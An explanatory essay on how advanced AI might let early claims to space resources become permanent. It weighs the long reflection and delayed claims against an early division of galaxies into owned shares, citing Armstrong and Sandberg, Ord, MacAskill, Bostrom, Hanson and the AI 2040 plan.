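# Lock-in of space resources: how early claims could become permanent, and how allocation could be kept open

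## Cosmic resources, enclosure and lock-in

Space resources are the matter and energy beyond Earth, including the sunlight that misses the planet, the metal and rock of asteroids, moons and other planets, and, much further out, other stars and galaxies. Nobody owns them (the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space), and for most of history nobody needed to ask who should, because nobody could reach them. Some researchers now argue that advanced AI could bring them within reach in decades rather than millennia. They also argue that the first division might be permanent, because the same technology would help early owners keep what they took. In that case, called lock-in of space resources, early claims, perhaps hasty or lopsided ones, would settle who has what for as long as civilisation lasts.

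### How much there is

The Sun gives off about 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, of which about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ reach Earth, according to *Energy from the Sun*, a teaching page from UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research. Earth's forests, farms and weather therefore all run on about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, put the number of stars in the Milky Way at about 250 billion. (The astronomy paper *A Map of the Universe* works with 200 billion. Nothing here turns on the difference.)

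Beyond the Milky Way, the expansion of space limits how far anyone could reach, because it carries distant galaxies away too fast to catch. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth today could eventually reach places now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. The observable universe extends to 46.4 billion light-years. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, and (16.5 / 46.4)³ is about 0.045, so anyone starting from Earth could affect less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe, and that share is shrinking. These figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion keeps accelerating. Ord warns that some evidence conflicts with this model and that the analysis would have to be redone if the expansion does not keep accelerating.

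Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the reachable universe, the region that probes leaving now could ever reach, contains about 116 million bright galaxies if the probes leave at half the speed of light and about 4.13 billion if they leave at 99% of it. *A Map of the Universe* puts the number of stars our radio signals will ever pass at about 2 × 10²¹, which is an upper limit for probes because they travel slower than light. Divided equally among eight billion people, that would be about 250 billion stars each, or roughly one Milky Way.

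Space has enough resources that people who want only a long and comfortable life probably don't need to compete for them, since a small fraction of one star would be enough for each person. But *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) points out that some values have no diminishing returns. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, or as much worship of a particular god, can always use another galaxy. If people with such values don't discount the future, their main concern will be how most of the resources in space are used, and they would compete for all of them.

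### Why AI brings the question forward

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox (if alien life is common, why do we see no sign of it?) by showing how easily a civilisation like ours could settle other galaxies. They were not writing about AI timelines, and gave humanity "the next few millennia" to develop AI and self-replicating machines. Their plan shows which parts of settling other galaxies are hard.

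Armstrong and Sandberg describe how Mercury could be turned into a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. One square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury would power the first machines, which would dig up the planet, launch the material into orbit and turn it into solar collectors. The collectors would beam energy back down to power more digging. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors are one-third efficient, that a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material, that half of the planet is usable, and that each batch takes five years to process and put in place. Under these assumptions, growth is exponential and Mercury is dismantled in a little over 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

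The swarm then powers fixed launchers, which fire probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries a rocket for braking and a replicator, a small machine that builds copies of itself and then an industry out of local rock. In the fusion version, launching about 1.5 billion probes at 9 × 10²⁰ joules each takes 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The launchers draw a third of the Sun's output and waste half of it, which leaves 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts for the probes. At that power, launching them all takes 21,600 seconds, the six hours in the paper's title.

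| Launch speed and braking rocket | Bright galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-ton replicator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of light speed, fission | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% of light speed, fusion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% of light speed, antimatter | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The last column matters more than the paper's title suggests. The 30-gram figure is a guess based on acorns and bacteria, while the 500-ton figure comes from a conservative 1980 engineering design, and nobody has built either. Armstrong and Sandberg treat the difference in time as unimportant because 11,400 years is negligible on a cosmic scale, but it is enormous on a political one. A six-hour campaign could be over before anyone objected, whereas one that takes millennia leaves time to bargain, sue or fight.

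The Mercury estimate has drawn criticism too. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 20 to 60 years for a Dyson swarm. When a reader asked where that range came from, its author conceded that it looked unsupported and said that Armstrong and Sandberg had not accounted for refining materials and building infrastructure, had probably allowed too long for making the collectors if AI does the work, and had picked a planet that people are unlikely to take apart. The first correction would lengthen the estimate and the second would shorten it. "Decades" seems a fair reading of the engineering, though the actual time could be much shorter or longer.

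Work on Mercury can't start now mostly because it would need too much skilled labour to design, repair and improvise. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. With AGI and capable robots, factories could build factories without waiting for people. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that AGI would probably lead to many centuries' worth of inventions in years or decades, and that widespread settlement of space could become possible surprisingly soon afterwards. As a rough guide to when this might start, he cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which in 2025 gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045. The argument assumes that AGI would cause explosive growth, which would then allow construction on the scale of planets. A reader who doubts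 that AGI would cause such growth should expect a much longer wait.

Settlers on Earth moved outwards in short hops, and a latecomer could usually find land a little further on. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes can reach a far galaxy about as easily as a near one, only more slowly, so it makes sense to launch at all of them more or less at once. If that is right, latecomers may have no frontier to move to.

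### Enclosure and first possession

For centuries, English villagers had customary rights to graze animals, cut turf and gather fuel on land that usually belonged by law to a lord. Landowners gradually ended these rights and hedged the land into private plots, at first by agreement or pressure and later, mostly between 1750 and 1850, through thousands of Acts of Parliament. Historians call this enclosure, and economists have measured its effects on harvests and inequality. The word now covers any step by which some people take hold of a resource that was open to all and others are excluded.

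The enclosure of English commons is only a loose analogy for claims on space. A common was open to the people of one village, who often had rules about how many cows each could put on it, whereas the galaxies have no defined group of users and no rules about how much each can take. But the same worry applies to space, because people who never used their access, and perhaps never knew they had it, can lose it permanently while others decide who owns what.

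The simplest way to enclose something is first possession, the rule that whoever takes an unowned thing first owns it. MacAskill calls it "finders keepers", and observes that under it the groups with the most power during early settlement would end up with essentially everything. The alternatives he considers also have problems. An auction favours whoever is richest when it is held. A principled procedure depends on the quality of its principles, and the people who write it may give little thought to who will hold power in a million years. First possession has the particular problem of rewarding haste. It also needs a test of what counts as taking, which could be a launch, a landing, or building collectors around the star, and claimants would race to meet whichever test was chosen.

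### What lock-in means

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by probability, whereas in ordinary speech a locked-in arrangement is one that nobody can get out of. Under their definition, a feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it beforehand and much less afterwards, with far fewer possibilities left that have a non-trivial chance. The probabilities are those that a very well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours, so an event does not count as lock-in merely because we have learned something. One of their examples is human extinction. Another is many independent groups sending waves of settlers into space in different directions, after which no worldwide agreement among them is feasible.

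Finnveden and colleagues chose this definition over the one in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), under which lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Ord's definition leaves unclear for whom change must be impossible. For example, a ruler's AI guardians may be physically able to change the constitution but built never to want to. Finnveden and colleagues found it hard to say what options such AIs have, so they define lock-in by what will happen rather than what could happen. They admit that their definition therefore fails to distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and is unlikely to change its mind, but would still listen to an argument.

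MacAskill thinks theirs is the best definition available but would still prefer another term. "Lock-in" suggests a state with no exit, which leaves out what he regards as some of the central cases, in which powerful people shape society a certain way and could change it but never do. Defining a locked-in state as one that persists doesn't help either. Suppose that either the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligence. The system of government might change beyond recognition under either, so that no state of society persists, yet which country came to dominate could still matter a great deal for the far future. The probabilistic definition has no sharp line at which uncertainty becomes "notable" or a reduction "significant", so on his reading lock-in is just a large amount of something that comes in degrees.

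He calls this persistent path-dependence. An effect is persistently path-dependent if it could easily have gone otherwise and lasts for a large part of civilisation's future. For his argument about what to work on, he also requires that the effect predictably change how good we should expect the future to be. "Lock-in" and "path-dependence" mostly describe the same events. "Lock-in" is convenient for a moment after which few outcomes remain likely, while "path-dependence" is better when the first division of resources strongly affects the last one but trade and gifts continue in between.

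Neither term means the same as "irreversible". English enclosure could have been reversed, though Parliament would have needed the money and votes to buy the land back and remove the hedges. Whether the launch of a probe to another galaxy is reversible depends on the probe's design. Radio travels at the speed of light and the probe slightly slower, so an order sent soon enough after launch will overtake it. If the builders designed the probe to receive and obey such orders, they can still tell it to turn the galaxy over to someone else. (MacAskill imagines the machines building a radio telescope array on arrival to get further instructions.) Without a receiver, the launch is irreversible unless somebody sends a faster machine after the probe.

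A claim may become permanent even if nothing prevents its reversal, and this counts as lock-in under the probabilistic definition. For example, an owner who lives for a billion years might be free to give back a galaxy at any time but never do it.

### Holders, rules and values

"Locking in the division of space" can mean fixing who holds the resources, which rule assigns them, or which values direct their use, and each can happen without the others.

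Suppose that star systems are defence-dominant, meaning that they are much easier to hold than to conquer, and that a hundred groups take what they can by first possession. Ownership might then stay the same for a very long time, but the owners' values could still change. An owner might convert to a new religion, or spend a million years on moral philosophy and then use its stars for something nobody today has thought of. The groups could also change the allocation rule for whatever is still unclaimed, for example by agreeing to distribute the remaining galaxies by lottery.

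Suppose the great powers sign a treaty under which every star system is auctioned again once every thousand years, and they build AI systems to enforce it that neither side can alter. MacAskill thinks treaties with that kind of enforcement would be possible in principle. The auction rule would be permanent, but any holder could be outbid. Or suppose all powerful actors come to share one creed and design their successors to share it. They could trade stars and rewrite property law as often as they liked, but they would still use the stars to serve the creed. Finnveden and colleagues call this global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced set and very probably none will ever adopt values from outside it.

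In practice the three affect one another. *Dos Capital*, an essay on wealth and AI, lists the conditions under which wise investors could end up owning galaxies. AI and robots must replace all labour, humans must remain the main owners of capital and keep making sensible decisions among more capable minds, nobody may redistribute very much, and everyone must go on respecting private claims of any size. The last two conditions concern the rule. Early wealth fixes who the holders are only if something else has already fixed property law, so there is good reason to be suspicious of any forecast that assumes owning shares will secure ownership of space resources.

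People also disagree about which of the three matters most. MacAskill puts values first, well ahead of whether some individual or regime survives. Someone who cares about fairness has reason to object, because a person left without a share has a complaint even if the owners use the stars well.

### Five views and the questions between them

Policy plans have begun to address the subject. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, has a supplement on space governance. A commenter on *AI 2040* notes that the supplement predicts that defining the exact bounds of torture and slavery will require thought from superintelligent AI, so even a very short list of prohibitions is hard to write in advance. Proposals and doubts about the division of space fall into five groups.

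- Claims should wait until after a long reflection, a period of moral and political deliberation before irreversible choices, which is one form of what MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, calls viatopia, a state of society that can still steer towards a very good future without having chosen one.
- People should divide space early into owned shares, while power is still spread widely enough for most of humanity to get one.
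- Governments should allocate in stages, assigning part of the resources now and the rest at later dates under rules that may be revised.
- Settlements may live as they please so long as each contains a "nightwatchman", an AI system that enforces a short universal code and nothing else.
- Rules made now will not bind anyone once superintelligence exists, and, as *On Owning Galaxies* argues, it takes a lack of imagination to suppose that today's property rights will carry over.

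Much of the disagreement is about facts rather than values, and it concerns four questions. The first is whether holdings can last for millions of years. If they cannot, early shares are worth little and the sceptics are largely right. The second is when a head start in space becomes decisive, since postponing allocation is safe only if nobody can become dominant during the wait. The third is whether later trade would correct a bad first division. If it would, the initial division matters much less, and an early split by a crude rule might do little harm. The fourth is whether provisional rules stay provisional, or whether those who gain from the first stage use their gains to cancel the second.

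## The case for postponing claims, and what waiting costs

MacAskill, Ord and others think that nobody yet knows what people ought to do with the galaxies, and that people should therefore put off choices they can't take back. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill lists the use of space resources and the rights of AI systems among the questions that people aren't yet wise enough to answer.

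For example, philosophers still disagree about whether it is good to create extra happy people, or only to make people happy who will exist anyway. An empty galaxy is an enormous loss on the first view but not on the second. If someone acted on the first view by filling galaxies with very happy minds, and the second view turned out to be right, there might be nobody left who could change course.

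### The long reflection and viatopia

Ord's *The Precipice* sets out three tasks for humanity, in order. The first is to reach existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. The second is the long reflection, in which people work out what they want before they take any bold step that might be irreversible. The third is to achieve humanity's potential. Ord compares the first two tasks to designing a constitution for humanity. He wants people to be confident enough about the broad shape of what they are aiming at, but he doesn't ask them to agree on everything.

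Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, suggests perhaps tens of thousands of years and gives spreading to the stars as its example of a decision that might justify the wait (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). MacAskill once suggested a million years. Ord gave his current view in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, an essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai (2026). He would ideally want thousands of years, with an upper limit of millions, after which we would start to lose an appreciable part of the future.

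Ord also said there that he had pictured the long reflection happening before superintelligence, helped by narrower, safer tools such as theorem provers, and that he thought MacAskill had too. But a critical essay, *The long reflection as the great stagnation*, quotes MacAskill describing a civilisation that already has vast intelligence by today's standards and then doesn't move to the stars for tens of thousands of years. The difference matters a lot for space. Before superintelligence, hardly anyone could settle space on a large scale, so a ban on large claims would restrain almost nobody, and the hard part would be holding back AI. After superintelligence, the ban would have to restrain people who could start dismantling Mercury immediately.

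MacAskill's newer idea, viatopia, is less specific. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* he describes it as a society on track for some near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. This definition doesn't specify whether or how long anyone should wait. A society in a long reflection could be a viatopia, and so could one that had already handed out a few star systems, provided it could still steer the rest towards a very good use.

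Dai doubts that a lack of time to think is people's main problem. He argues that humans have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, don't realise how bad they are, and care about status far more than they admit. A society with those flaws could reflect for ten thousand years and end up confidently wrong. Ord replied that he would count fixing such flaws as part of the long reflection. He is optimistic because people have made a great deal of moral progress over the last three thousand years, mostly by messy and unplanned means. Dai bases his own hope on the same progress, though he calls it mysterious. If nobody knows why it happened, nobody can be sure that it will continue in a world full of persuasive AI, which weakens the case for a long wait.

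### What the restrictions would be, and who would have to agree

The restrictions in the Forethought essay are much more modest than a long reflection. MacAskill offers them as ideas that need more research, and says they could come from multilateral treaties or from decisions by leading countries, especially the United States. He doesn't say who would have to sign each one, so the right-hand column below is an inference from how each restriction would work.

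| Restriction | What it would do | Who would have to agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban by type or quantity | Forbid anyone to own or use certain space resources, or more than a set amount | Every state that could extract them, which means at least the United States and China |
| Multilateral approval | Make each claimant get other states' consent before claiming or using a resource | The same states, who would also have to agree on a voting rule |
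| Non-binding accords and norms | Set expectations without penalties | Any governments and companies that are willing, a few at a time |
| Conditional trigger | Bring a restriction into force only once an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's | The same states as for the restriction itself, plus someone they all trust to say when the condition holds |
| Extrasolar clause | Make travel beyond the solar system, or claims to anything there, depend on international agreement, or allow such travel only for verified science | A single legislature for a clause in national law, or all the parties for a clause in a treaty |

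The first two look very hard to get. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, a profile by a careers-advice non-profit, says that the Moon Agreement of 1979 tried to set fairly demanding rules on natural resources in space, but the biggest space powers did not join. Since then governments have moved the other way. A 2015 American law grants citizens and companies property rights in what they extract, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws to attract space-mining companies. Countries are divided even over non-binding principles. The United States leads one set, the Artemis Accords, while China and Russia are setting up a rival framework for the Moon.

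MacAskill thinks the extrasolar clause could be adopted without much pushback. 80,000 Hours suggests a reason agreement on such distant matters might be easier: a particular nation is less likely than humanity as a whole to survive to a distant date, so governments care less about distant gains than humanity should, and may be willing to vote generously on them to show goodwill with little sacrifice. It adds that it isn't obvious whether this happens in practice. If it does, this generosity will last only while other stars seem distant, because a government that expected to launch probes in ten years would read the clause much more carefully.

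MacAskill complains that the relevant parties don't take proposals about space expansion seriously, presumably because they think very rapid expansion is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. That disbelief may make the clause easier to pass, but it also makes it hard to get anyone to work on it. He suggests explaining to experts in space law that rapid expansion is possible, and settling which private uses of space resources would violate the Outer Space Treaty, which is currently unclear. He also points out that the treaty repeatedly refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as if the rest of the solar system were an afterthought, though it holds vastly more resources than the Moon does.

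A conditional trigger is attractive because governments can sign it without giving up anything today, but it is hard to tell when the condition has been met. An intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems do the research that makes AI better, could begin inside one company's data centres. That company would be the first to know and might have reasons to keep quiet.

The 1% trigger looks more objective, but it depends on what counts as the space economy. 80,000 Hours puts the private space industry at just over $300 billion, which is already about 0.3% of a world economy of a little over $100 trillion a year. Most of that comes from satellites and the services they provide, so roughly four times as much satellite broadband and navigation could set off the restriction before anyone had mined an asteroid. A sensible version would count only materials and energy taken from beyond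 Earth's orbit.

The trigger could also go off too late. Going from 1% of Earth's economy to 100% takes between six and seven doublings. If robots were building robots and the space economy doubled every six months (a rate MacAskill uses as an example of highly destabilising growth), it would overtake an unchanged Earth economy in a little over three years. Diplomats would have that long to bring the rules into force, while the industry kept growing. The trigger seems useful only if the signatories agree the rules, and the means of checking them, before it goes off.

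An agreement to leave the solar system alone would have a second benefit, which doesn't depend on moral uncertainty. So little of the Sun's output reaches Earth that a civilisation that left the rest alone could use only about a billionth as much solar energy. MacAskill lists this as one way to slow an industrial explosion. Even people with no interest in a long reflection might want such an agreement, because a slower explosion would give governments more time to react.

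### How much is lost by waiting

The best-known argument about what is lost through delay is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, has 10¹³ stars. With advanced nanotechnology, the resources of one star might support 10⁴² computing operations per second, while a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer. The supercluster could therefore run 10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated human minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, every century of delay means losing 10³⁸ potential lives, or around 10²⁹ a second.

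Many people doubt that a simulated mind would be a person, so Bostrom repeats the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star. Each second of delay then loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom nevertheless argues against hurrying, at least for utilitarians who want as much total well-being as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas anything people do today might speed up or slow down settlement by years or decades. A small change in the chance that settlement ever happens therefore matters far more than a change in its date. He estimates that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential) by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now typically use that phrase to mean the loss from failed or flawed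 expansion, which is a reason to be careful, rather than the loss from delay.

Ord works out how fast the reachable universe shrinks. Its radius of 16.5 billion light-years falls by about one light-year each year, so the proportion of its volume lost is about 3 / 16.5 billion (the 3 comes from cubing the radius), or one part in 5.5 billion, which he rounds to one in 5 billion. That comes to about three galaxies a year out of some 20 billion. (Armstrong and Sandberg's smaller totals count only bright galaxies.)

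The table applies that rate to three waits and also gives a second estimate, based on Bostrom's exchange rate. If a delay of more than 10 million years loses 1% of the value at stake, each year of delay loses less than one billionth of it. This is higher than Ord's rate, which covers only the galaxies that move out of reach, but it is meant to cover everything lost by starting late, including unused starlight.

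| Length of wait | Reachable volume lost, at Ord's rate | Galaxies lost | Most that the wait could cost, at Bostrom's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 years | 0.000002% (1 part in 50 million) | 300 | 0.00001% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% (1 part in 500,000) | 30,000 | 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 years | 0.02% (1 part in 5,000) | 3 million | 0.1% |

Ord admits that losing three hundred galaxies in a century is beyond ordinary comprehension, but he argues that for most purposes the proportion lost is what matters. If a million years of thought led people to use each remaining galaxy even 0.1% better, the gain would outweigh the loss. Faster ships would also make up for the delay. On Ord's simple model, the reachable radius is proportional to the ship's speed, so a ship that is 1% faster can reach about 3% more volume, which is as much as the universe's expansion puts out of reach in 150 million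 years. The losses become serious only over periods much longer than a million years, reaching about 2% after 100 million years and 20% after a billion by Ord's estimate.

The expansion of space is therefore a poor reason to rush, but danger on Earth might be a better one. A civilisation that stays at home may run a greater risk of extinction, because a disaster that destroys one planet would spare settlements elsewhere. If staying adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year, the added risk over 10,000 years is about 1%, which is 5,000 times the loss from the expansion over the same period. This is presumably why Ord puts existential security before the long reflection. It is also a reason to let people build self-sufficient settlements in the solar system while the larger claims wait, though some dangers, such as a hostile superintelligence, could follow people to Mars.

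Waiting looks worse to someone who cares mainly about people alive now. Bostrom considers a version of utilitarianism on which we have duties only to people who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create a life is no loss. Such a utilitarian should care about speed as well as safety, because people alive today can benefit from space resources only if technology to stop ageing arrives in time for them. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of that below about 1%. But these people need medicine most urgently, and a ban on claiming galaxies needn't delay it. They would lose out only if astronomically more resources could keep making their lives much better, which Bostrom thinks is possible for people with greatly expanded minds.

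All these sums rest on the assumption that the people who eventually decide will decide at least as well as people would now. Ord notes that over very long periods a civilisation's values might drift until it abandons its original aims, and he is unsure whether that would generally be good or bad. How much is lost by waiting depends much more on who is in charge at the end than on cosmology, because a dictator taking over during the wait would be far worse than losing the galaxies.

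### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, attacks the idea on this point. He argues that many people's small choices tend to move in the same direction, and within a few decades often add up to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Preventing all practically irreversible change for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war, which requires stopping only a few exceptional events. In Hanson's view, such coordination would deserve the name "world government".

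Hanson also thinks the long reflection might never end. People raised in a static world of debate about values would come to see it as proper, and perhaps as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could block this. Hanson quotes a similar worry from Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, where Stocker asks why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop. Stocker also doubts that humanity could eliminate existential risk without first making momentous and irreversible political choices, such as setting up a global government, so the reflection would come too late to inform some of the choices it was meant to guide.

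Ord calls this a straw man. In the discussion under Dai's essay, he says that neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed banning all new technologies and choices until the reflection was over. They want to hold back only radical steps, such as superintelligence and a diaspora of humanity throughout the galaxy. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly suggests allowing changes that are very hard to reverse and forbidding only those that nobody could reverse even in principle. Another commenter objects that this test would forbid almost nothing, because with enough money and coordination people could reverse almost anything short of extinction.

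Ord's reply answers the first half of Hanson's objection better than the second. An authority that only has to stop mass launches and very large claims can leave fashion, religion, medicine and most of the economy alone. It would still have to watch everyone able to launch for as long as the wait lasted. That is a lot of power, but much less than it would need to freeze a whole society.

The worry about permanence remains, because any wait needs a rule for ending it. If every state must consent before anyone settles the stars, one state can prolong the wait forever. If a majority is enough, a coalition of the strongest can open up space when it suits them. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill proposes starting with short pauses and letting people decide each time whether they need longer. He imagines the country that leads in AI calling a global convention, with one month to write a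 constitution that covers, among other things, how to allocate space resources. The delegates might use the month to adopt a temporary constitution for a year, and then negotiate again. Like laws that expire unless renewed, this arrangement makes an endless wait less likely, but it gives the advantage to those who want to start, since they need only block a renewal.

MacAskill also describes how the same process could go wrong. A government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40, a pattern he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A body in charge of the wait could extend its rule this way. One commenter on his essay says a series of ever longer constitutions already looks like a gradual slide into lock-in. Another expects people who favour fast technological progress to oppose even the one-month pause, because they would see it as the start of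 a slippery slope.

Other respondents accept that the long reflection has a dark side but argue that the alternatives are worse. One forum participant would prefer an endless reflection to extinction, or to a future in which economic competition between edited copies of human minds wears away everything people value. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by such copies, and another commenter prefers an unconstrained version of it to an endless reflection. This part of the dispute is about values, so better evidence about world government wouldn't settle it.

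### The actor who does not wait

If a hundred governments and companies agree to leave the asteroids, Mercury and the stars alone and one of them cheats, the cheat has no competition for any of it, and the others' restraint leaves it more to claim. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each party does better by going ahead whether or not the others wait. They can all end up racing even if every one of them would have preferred that everybody wait.

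MacAskill discusses the same dilemma for agreements to slow down AI, which either the United States or China might break in the hope of getting ahead before the other found out. He sees two reasons for hope. Leaders already in a strong position have little wish to gamble on a new world order, and espionage would make cheating hard to hide. If each side can see what the other is doing and respond, they are in a repeated game, which makes cooperation much easier. He expects physical construction to be easier to regulate than software because it is visible and slower.

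That helps with the early stages of a grab within the solar system. Nobody could take Mercury apart in secret, and on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures the job would last about three decades. But repeated games favour cooperation only while the injured side can still hit back. As the Forethought essay itself warns, a country or company that seized the solar system's resources might turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority, and outgrow everyone else without firing a shot. After that there would be no next round. (How long a lead this would take is a separate question.)

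Other stars are harder to police. In Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion design, launching one probe takes 9 × 10²⁰ joules. Ord estimates that humanity controls about 12 trillion watts, so a single launch would use more than two years of that output, and nobody could do that unnoticed. But solar collectors capturing a millionth of the Sun's output could supply the energy in under five seconds, even if half of it were wasted. Because each probe carries a replicator, one successful launch could be enough. An extrasolar ban would therefore be hard to enforce if the signatories let industry in the solar system grow freely, unless inspectors could watch every launcher.

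One commenter in the forum discussion thinks it is unrealistic to forbid something like a cure for ageing, which people want for themselves, but possible to delay technologies that are very expensive and don't clearly benefit their developers. For most people, a probe to another galaxy fits that description, since it wouldn't arrive for millions of years. The exceptions are the people described earlier who want as many galaxies as possible for some cause, and just one of them with a launcher could end the delay.

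80,000 Hours concludes that serious delay may sometimes need more multilateral agreement than anyone can get, given how much companies stand to earn in space and how much armed forces depend on it. It finds deciding in advance how to allocate property in space, settle disputes over it and restrict weapons there especially promising. It also warns that a rush to settle space with few rules could make it far harder to agree later to stop and reflect. Even people who want to wait therefore have a reason to agree in advance about who would get what if the wait broke down.

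## The case for dividing space resources early into owned shares

Supporters of an early division see it as insurance in case waiting fails, but also as a way to reduce the harm a scramble for space can do long before anyone launches a probe. If the American and Chinese governments both believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will take the galaxies, each has an extra reason to hurry and to skimp on safety. Coming first is worth much less if each already holds a share that the other recognises.

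### What an agreed division would prevent

Racing in space would waste energy. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on how to police distant settlements, describes a free-for-all in which people burn resources to launch more and faster probes so that they arrive first. Accelerating a kilogram to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy as accelerating it to 99%. Leaving aside the expansion of space, the faster probe would reach a galaxy a billion light-years away about nine million years sooner, on a journey of just over a billion years. An owner with a secure title would rarely use that much extra energy to save less than 1% of the travel time, but two rivals for the galaxy might both do so without either gaining a lead.

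Economists often model a contest by assuming that each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. In this model, n equally matched contestants together spend (n − 1)/n of the prize's value, which is half for two contestants and 90% for ten. A race for the galaxies might waste much less, because it may not be possible to harvest most of a star's energy fast enough to use it for racing. Forethought says the size of the loss is unclear, but warns that racing would favour "locust" values, held by groups that only want to acquire and consume.

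An agreed division also gives each party something to lose in a war. Suppose two equally strong powers could fight, with the winner taking everything. A government that mainly wants its people to be safe and rich would find half the reachable universe nearly as good as all of it, so it would much prefer an even split to a 50% chance of getting everything. The argument is weaker for a leader who values every extra galaxy as much as the last. If he thinks he has a 70% chance of winning, he will accept an even split only if he expects the war to destroy more than about 29% of the prize.

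So the parties need to agree while nobody is far ahead, and that period may be short. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to *AI 2040*, gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would have grown about ninefold relative to China's. The stronger government might by then find an even split absurd, even if both would have signed it in the first year.

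A share would appeal to ordinary people because they would keep it without having to work. *AI 2040* describes a world in which only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, according to the podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The rest live on a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten worries that such an income might not be secure. Workers today can withdraw their labour if the pay is too low, but people whom nobody needs to employ couldn't stop a government from halving the payments of those with the wrong politics.

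Owning a share of space resources is safer than receiving a dividend from them, mainly because powerful people would hold deeds under the same law and would have reason to object if the state started cancelling deeds. A government could still cancel them, just as it could cut a dividend.

Another, older argument is that people invest in risky projects only if they expect to keep the gains. *Exploring New Frontiers in Space Policy and Property Rights* (2021), a chapter of the White House's annual Economic Report of the President, uses this argument to defend property rights in space. It is a good reason to let a company own the asteroid mine it builds, but a much weaker reason to hand out galaxies, because most of the new owners would have built nothing there and couldn't start for a long time.

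### What AI 2040 proposes

*AI 2040: Plan A* sets out the most detailed scheme for an early division in its epilogue and its supplement on space governance. Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors put the chance of something like the plan happening at 5–20%. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan's authors kept the space material out of the main text because they feared that discussing which type of auction should decide who gets how many galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

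"Early" here means before space is settled but after superintelligence. In the scenario, governments keep AI at about the level of top human experts during the later 2030s. The superintelligent systems that follow work out whatever philosophy they can and help human governments plan the settlement of space. The plan therefore includes some of the reflection that others want before any division, but it doesn't make anyone wait thousands of years.

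According to critics and commenters, the scheme gives everyone a claim to space, which they may trade for assets on Earth. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the forum post announcing the scenario, puts each claim at about one ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two galaxies by Ord's count of 20 billion. In the epilogue, some people buy up other people's galaxies, so permanent ownership of space ends up reflecting the wealth people held before AGI. The epilogue openly accepts a permanent underclass, though one that is rich by 2026 standards.

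The supplement raises the idea of a waiting period before anyone may sell, though it calls this somewhat paternalistic. The wait would presumably give people time to learn what a galaxy is worth before they sell it for too little. The supplement also mentions the possibility of handing out the resources in stages over many centuries.

The commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* doubts that most people would sell, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. All the world's assets in early 2026 were worth roughly $500 trillion, or about $62,500 per person. If buyers offered all of it for everybody's claims, the average seller would get less than one month's dividend at the 2035 rate. Buyers would be far richer by then, but sellers would be too, and they would feel less need for the money. Still, people who don't care about distant galaxies might accept almost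 any price, so the outcome depends on how many of them there are.

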